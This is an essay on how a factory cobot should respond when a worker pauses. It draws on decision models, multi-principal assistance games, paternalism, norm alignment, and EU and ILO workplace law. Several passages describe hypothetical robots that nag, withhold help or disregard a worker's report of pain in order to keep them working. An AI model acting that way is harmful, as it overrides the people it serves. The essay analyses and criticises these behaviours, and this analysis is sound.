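A robot that can't ask will urge the worker if p is above 10/12, or about 0.83. The first robot therefore waits and the second urges, even though they saw the same pause and differ only in β, a noise parameter that nobody can measure reliably. If the robots can ask, both will, because asking is best whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.98. Being able to ask makes a robot's response depend much less on β, which is a strong argument for asking.

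Asking would still be the best response at both beliefs if the penalty for a question were 1 instead of 0.2. The harm from urging matters more when the robot can't ask. If a designer set this harm at 3 instead of 10, a robot that couldn't ask would urge whenever p was above 0.6.

The calculation considers only two explanations, and a worker who has noticed a burr in the last housing fits neither. "Do you want to finish or rest?" would be an awkward question for this worker, but "What would you like to do?" lets them mention the burr, which gives the robot an explanation it didn't have. Open answers are harder to interpret, but language models have made interpreting them more practical.

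### When asking stops helping

So far the worker has always given a true answer. But someone who needs rest may say they want to finish, because a supervisor might see the answer or because they don't want to seem weak. If a fraction g of the workers who need rest do this, and the robot urges everyone who says they want to finish, asking is worth:

p − 0.2 − 10g(1 − p)

At a belief of 0.55, the robot would otherwise wait, and asking is better only if g is below 0.2. A few guarded answers are enough to make the question do more harm than good. At 0.85, the robot would otherwise urge everyone to continue, so even rather unreliable answers spare some tired workers, and asking is better until g reaches about 0.87.

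Much of this harm comes from how the robot responds to the answer. When a worker says they want to finish, the robot doesn't need to say "please carry on". It can silently hold the next housing ready, which makes it easier for a worker who gave a guarded answer to change their mind.

Questions can also push people back to work. Suppose a robot asks every thirty seconds, and each question leads one in ten of the workers who need rest and are still resting to pick up the driver again, just to be left in peace. After six questions, or three minutes, about 47 per cent of them will have gone back to work, although the robot never told anyone to continue. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but people do give in to a robot that keeps objecting, and a worker may well hear a repeated question as an objection.

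The robot's model needs to include the effect of its own questions, as well as the effect of its urging. If the robot assumes that answers are sometimes wrong and treats each one as independent evidence, it has a reason to ask again to become more certain. But a worker who has said "I want to rest" twice and then says "fine, I'll finish" has probably learned which answer ends the conversation.

Benavoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that a robot defers less when questions carry a penalty, so penalizing questions creates the opposite risk. In this example, if the designer sets the penalty above 1.5 to prevent nagging, a robot with p at 0.85 will skip the question and urge the worker at once. It would be safer to limit how often the robot may ask, and to have it wait once it reaches the limit.

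Some workers won't answer. They may not have heard the question over the noise of the line, may be in too much pain to talk, or may think their reasons are none of the robot's business. A robot that treats silence as permission to continue would misread all of them.

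## Who has the authority to decide that the worker may stop?

The standard assistance game has one person in it, and the robot serves that person's reward function. The gearbox bench involves at least two people. The employer bought the cobot, chose its settings and wants the batch finished, while the worker has to stand next to the cobot. When the worker puts down the driver with twelve housings left, someone must already have decided whose reward the robot should raise, and the standard game doesn't include that decision.

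### One robot, two people to serve

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that acts for several people at once. Each person has a private reward function. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function, which combines everyone's rewards into one score. That score might be the sum of the rewards, for instance, or the lowest of them.

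Suppose finishing tonight is worth 12 to the employer and −5 to a worker with a sore wrist, and stopping is worth 0 to both. A robot that maximises the sum of the two values will urge the worker on, because finishing totals 7. A robot that maximises the lower of the two values will leave the worker alone, because the lower value is −5 for finishing and 0 for stopping. Both robots have exact information about what each person wants and differ only in the rule for combining the values, which the employer or the manufacturer will probably have chosen.

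The rewards also need a common scale. For part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to 1. With two options, if the one a person likes less counts as 0, the other counts as 1, however much is at stake. An employer's loss of an evening's output then counts as much as a worker's loss of the use of a hand for a month. But if people can report rewards of any size, whoever reports the largest gets their preferred option.

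People may also mislead the robot on purpose. Suppose the robot sets the pace at the average of what the employer and the worker seem to want. If the employer wants 12 housings an hour and the worker wants 8, it chooses 10. The employer can raise the average to 12 by behaving as if they wanted 16, and the worker can respond by working very slowly. In a small simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, a person did best by behaving honestly when the other person wanted similar things, but did better by acting in a way they wouldn't otherwise have chosen when the two wanted different things.

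This is an instance of a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Any procedure that chooses among three or more outcomes either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes gives someone a reason to misstate their preferences. With only two outcomes, such as carrying on and stopping, a vote can avoid both problems. But one employer and one worker would tie whenever they disagreed, and the robot would have to ignore every option in between, such as a slower pace.

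Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper with the same main title, propose a way round the theorem. People have less reason to mislead the robot if they have to live with what they do while it is watching. Each person then cares about:

w × reward from their own behaviour + reward from what the robot does later

If w is large enough, honesty is always best. A moderate w also makes reasons to mislead less common. In a vote among three people over three options, a voter had some reason to mislead under a third of all possible preferences when w was 0, and under a ninth when w was 1.

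At the workbench, this would keep the worker honest more reliably than it would the employer. A worker who fakes exhaustion by slowing down may lose a bonus, but a manager who exaggerates the target doesn't suffer the resulting wrist strain. The manager has a comparable reason to be honest only if the firm bears the full cost of overtime and injuries.

The second paper also shows why it isn't enough to learn each person's favourite option. I have put its example into gearboxes:

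| | Finish tonight | Six now, six tomorrow | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worker | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The compromise has the highest total, although neither person would pick it first. To learn people's second choices, Fickinger and colleagues have the robot grant each choice only the first time a person makes it, which gives them a reason to choose something else next time. A cobot that did this would grant a worker's first stop and refuse the second, to learn what the worker would settle for. Although the method is a clever way to share a machine, it would be terrible to refuse a stop to someone with a sore wrist, and nothing in the model explains the difference.

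Fickinger and colleagues do name the employer's problem. They discuss Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Tay's creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. Fickinger and colleagues call this "user/creator misalignment", but they set it aside to concentrate on how to stop users from manipulating or exaggerating. A cobot has the same misalignment if its buyer and user want different things.

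### A bad decision can still be the worker's to make

A worker can have the authority to stop even if stopping is bad for them. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would do them good, and the surgeon may not operate however certain the benefit is. Similarly, a robot with an excellent model of human irrationality may have more information about the worker's welfare than the worker does, but it has no authority over the decision to stop.

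A social welfare function represents this badly. A designer could subtract 5 from the total whenever the robot overrides someone, but the employer's gain of 12 would outweigh the penalty. Authority works better as a limit on the options:

robot's choice = the best action among those the worker's decision leaves open

The absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues would give to a shutdown instruction has much the same effect. What neither version settles is which decisions are the worker's. At most workplaces the division is roughly this:

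| Decision | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the worker's hands keep working | The worker |
| Whether the arm must stop | Anyone at the bench |
| When the batch is due | The employer |
| Whether to pay for the pause or complain about it | The employer, within the law and the contract |

The robot isn't in the table because it has no authority of its own. An employer can have it pass on a request, but the request is still the employer's, and the worker should be able to tell. The robot should say "Your supervisor asks whether you can finish tonight" rather than "please carry on", so that the worker knows who is asking and can answer that person. An employer also can't give a robot authority that the employer lacks, so a manager who isn't allowed to keep a worker at the bench can't have a robot do it.

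An employment contract gives the employer a claim to the work, but not control over the worker's movements. A worker who breaks the contract by stopping may lose pay or get a warning, but a manager imposes those penalties afterwards, usually after hearing the worker's side. The objection that workers have sold their time, and so have no right to pause, is therefore only partly right.

### The case for stepping in

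Paternalism means acting against a person's wishes for that person's own good. Soft paternalists would do so only if the person's choice is uninformed or not really voluntary. Hard paternalists would sometimes do so even if the choice is informed and voluntary. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall in the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the man is in his right mind, the passer-by may warn him but must then let him cross.

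At the bench, soft paternalism supports giving the worker information, such as correcting a belief that the cobot can seat the last gears by itself. The worker then knows what they are choosing, and soft paternalism doesn't support any further intervention.

Tiredness is a good reason to stop, even though it impairs judgement and a designer might argue that a tired worker isn't choosing freely. A mistaken stop also does less harm than a mistaken decision to continue. A robot designed to account for tired workers' impaired judgement would therefore suggest breaks far more often than it objected to them.

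Hard paternalism is already common in factories. Employers make people wear eye protection, for example, even if they fully understand the risk. Vecellio Segate and Daly's proposal to have smart cobots enforce safety rules on workers would extend this. But a rule about goggles protects people, applies to everyone at the bench, and comes from somebody workers can challenge. A robot that presses one person to finish a batch acts on its own guess about that person and pushes them towards more exertion. It is also unclear whom the worker could hold responsible for a bad guess. Vecellio Segate and Daly ask how the law should divide liability among programmers, managers, owners, shareholders, operators and supervisors.

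Pressing the worker to continue often isn't even paternalism, because it isn't for the worker's own good. For example, the finished batch may be worth 12 to the employer and nothing to the worker.

**Commitments made in advance.** A worker can ask the robot in the morning to push them in the afternoon. The classic precedent is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. The crew were right to ignore him because he had foreseen what would change his mind, and obeying him would have been fatal. A worker, by contrast, usually makes the morning request without knowing that their wrist will be sore later, and letting them stop only delays a batch.

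Such a request still entitles the robot to say, "You asked me this morning to mention the batch." The worker can then cancel the instruction by saying no. If managers expect everyone to make the request, it isn't really the worker's own. Workers can also commit in advance to stopping by telling the robot to present no housings after four o'clock, an instruction it can follow by doing nothing.

**Danger to others.** Mill thought that preventing harm to other people was the only good reason to compel a competent adult. If the worker walks off and leaves a gearbox hanging from a hoist above an aisle, someone has to deal with it, but it rarely has to be the worker. The robot can steady the load, warn people in the aisle and call for help. A colleague who has to stay late because of the unfinished batch has a fair complaint but isn't in danger, and treating lateness as danger would let any deadline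 justify pressing people to work.

The hardest case is when the worker and the cobot are lifting a load together, such as a 30-kilogram gearbox, and the worker says "stop". If the cobot can hold 30 kilograms, it should take the weight at once so that the worker can let go. If it can hold only 20, the gearbox will fall when the worker lets go, so the cobot should say "hold on, I'm lowering it" and put the load down, which might take three seconds.

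For those three seconds the robot is pressuring someone to work, and it is right to, because otherwise a foot would be crushed and because it uses the time to carry out the stop. As with any stop, the length of the delay should depend on the load, not on the robot's assessment of the worker's decision. The employer could also have avoided the problem by keeping shared loads below 20 kilograms.

These cases are easier to judge if we separate what the robot does:

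| What the robot does | Example | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | Won't present a housing while a guard is open | Its own action could hurt someone |
| Delays a stop | Lowers a shared load before halting | An immediate stop would be dangerous |
| Presses the worker to continue | "Please carry on" | Very little, beyond the seconds it takes to make a stop safe |

A cobot can also pressure a worker by refusing to help. If it withheld help with heavy lifts until the worker had finished the batch, it would technically only be refusing to help, but the purpose of the refusal would be to keep the worker going.

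### Should robots follow norms instead?

Matthias Scheutz, who runs the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University, thinks robots should follow social norms rather than try to match people's values. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, he proposes the term "norm alignment" because, he says, machines have no values and societies regulate behaviour through norms. His example is opening an umbrella during a meeting, which breaks a norm but offends nobody's values. He would give a robot the law and a few broad principles, such as not stealing and being polite, then have it learn local customs.

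At the bench, a norm such as "when someone steps back, hold still and don't comment" has the advantage of not requiring a reward function, β or a theory of human bias. The robot has to notice that the worker has stepped back, but it doesn't have to work out why, which it couldn't determine from behaviour alone.

Scheutz described such a rule in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (Robohub, 2016). His laboratory's robot may decline an instruction if carrying it out could cause harm, as when someone tells a robot car to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it. The rule lets a robot refuse to act but doesn't let it make a person act, so it supports refusing to help but not telling a worker "please carry on". Taken literally, it is also very broad, since almost any movement could hurt somebody. Scheutz acknowledged that his programs were a long way from handling the situations he described.

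In a factory where nobody dares to stop before the bell, a robot that picks up local customs will learn that people don't stop early. The law and the broad principles therefore have to take priority over custom, and somebody has to write them into the robot. A language model would be an unreliable substitute because it could invent a factory rule about breaks. When Scheutz asked ChatGPT about himself, it credited him with a plausible book that he had never written.

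His laboratory deals with authority more directly than any welfare function does. Its robots have built-in access control, so each one records who may give it instructions and accepts new facts only from people on its trusted list. For a cobot, it matters who fills in that list. If the employer does and leaves the worker off, the robot will not accept "my wrist hurts" as a fact. Workers ought to be on the list by default for facts about their own pain and whether they have stopped.

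Norms also matter because a cobot changes how people at work treat one another. Before it arrived, a colleague may have held the housing. A worker who needed to stop would have told that colleague, who might have covered for ten minutes and expected the same in return. A cobot may instead record the pause in a log that only a supervisor reads. If the worker gets as much rest as before, a robot that measured each person's reward would detect no loss, even though the two people no longer exchange favours and get less practice in making allowances.

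People may also carry habits from working with a robot into how they treat each other. If the robot objects to every pause, workers might start to expect explanations from their colleagues. This is a conjecture, and the effect could be the opposite, because someone who is shy of admitting tiredness to a colleague may find it easier to tell a machine. But the possibility is a reason to judge a cobot by how it affects relations between the people around it, as well as by how well it serves each of them.

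### Leaving dangerous work

Article 13 of the International Labour Organization's Occupational Safety and Health Convention (No. 155, from 1981) protects workers from "undue consequences", in line with national conditions and practice, when they remove themselves from work that they have "reasonable justification" to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. A worker can be wrong about the danger and still be protected. Under Article 19, the worker must report the danger to a supervisor immediately, and the employer can't require anyone to return while it continues.

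The convention binds the countries that have ratified it. Since 2022 it has also been one of the organisation's fundamental conventions, so every member state has a duty to respect its principles.

Under Article 8 of Directive 89/391, the European Union's framework law on safety at work, workers who leave in the event of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" may not suffer any disadvantage for doing so. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which differ in detail. French law, for example, protects a worker who has reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists.

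The same article requires employers not to ask people to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains, except in exceptional and properly justified cases. This could apply to what a cobot says. If a worker has stopped after smelling hot oil, a fire is about to start, and the employer's robot says "please carry on", the employer has arguably asked the worker to resume.

However, these rules cover few of the reasons the gearbox worker might stop. Hot oil may well count as an imminent and serious danger, but a burr in a housing doesn't unless it endangers someone. A sudden sharp pain might qualify, but an ache that has built up over the afternoon is hard to call imminent and serious, even if it leads to a lasting injury. The rules don't cover wanting to rest or losing interest in the batch.

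### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI outright and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the dates. These are the ones that matter for a cobot:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
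| Requirements for AI that evaluates workers or allocates tasks by their behaviour | 2 December 2027 |
| Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, through the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 amendments added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but did not change the wording of the two older bans. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), breaking a ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

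**Manipulation.** Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

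The ban doesn't cover most urging. "There are twelve units left" is true, and "please carry on" is an open request. A robot that falsely told a worker in pain that the supervisor had forbidden breaks would come much closer to violating the ban, particularly if the worker then suffered a lasting injury. A robot that had learned by trial and error which phrases get people back to work is harder to classify, because its designer may never have chosen a manipulative technique. Whatever the technique, the ban requires significant harm, so it doesn't protect a worker who only loses a rest.

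Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. The Commission also interprets the exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it for general monitoring of stress.

The act's recitals don't count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A cobot may therefore estimate a worker's tiredness from muscle signals without breaking this ban, but it may not infer frustration from the worker's face except for medical or safety reasons. The recital's list of emotions doesn't include boredom, but the list is only illustrative and boredom probably counts as one.

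This gives designers another reason, a legal one, to model tiredness rather than enthusiasm. The difference is less clear in practice, because drooping shoulders can mean tiredness or boredom, and a manufacturer could sell a boredom detector as a fatigue detector. Data on fatigue or pain may also be health data, which European data protection law restricts separately.

**Human oversight.** Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. But Article 26 leaves the choice of overseer to the organisation using the system, provided that person has the competence, training and authority for the role. At the gearbox bench, the overseer could be a supervisor in an office rather than the worker.

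The date these requirements take effect depends on what the software is for. A module that scores the worker's pauses to evaluate performance is high-risk under Annex III, the act's list of sensitive uses, so Article 14 will apply to it from 2 December 2027. Models already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

AI that performs a safety function in a machine is regulated differently. Laura Caroli reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that a dispute over industrial AI nearly derailed the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery and other regulated products from the act, arguing that they were already heavily regulated. Most of the high-risk requirements, including the one on oversight, were eventually moved into the machinery rules. The move leaves out Article 26, which also requires employers to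 tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace.

Article 2(2) of the amended act now lists the only provisions that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 5 isn't among them. Read literally, this would exempt such systems from the bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions. The omission probably makes little difference to a cobot's urging, because under the amended Article 6, software used solely for user assistance or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, isn't a safety component. A separate module that talks to workers should therefore normally remain subject to the bans. But a manufacturer that built speech and safety functions into a single AI system could try to argue that the system is exempt.

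### A pause with no danger in it

Suppose the worker is safe and well but wants to stop for ten minutes. Nobody may force them to continue, because European and international law prohibit forced labour, but they have no general right to stop without consequences.

The EU's Working Time Directive (2003/88) entitles people to a rest break if their working day is longer than six hours. Collective agreements or national law set the break's length and terms, and the directive doesn't entitle workers to choose when to take it. Directive 89/391 requires employers to adapt work to the individual and, in particular, to alleviate monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate. This is an argument against letting a cobot set the pace, but the duty is general, and a worker can't easily invoke it to stop at a particular moment.

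Whether a worker may take an ordinary pause therefore depends mostly on the contract, any collective agreement, national rules on discipline and dismissal, and the supervisor's good sense. Under these arrangements, a short unexplained pause is often too trivial to mention. That tolerance is easily lost when a machine records every pause, because a supervisor who would never have remarked on ten minutes may feel obliged to act on a weekly total.

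Workers have the most influence before the cobot arrives. Directive 89/391 requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect safety and health. In Germany, works councils also have a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. Workers can use either process to ask whether the cobot will comment on pauses or record them under workers' names, and who will see the record.
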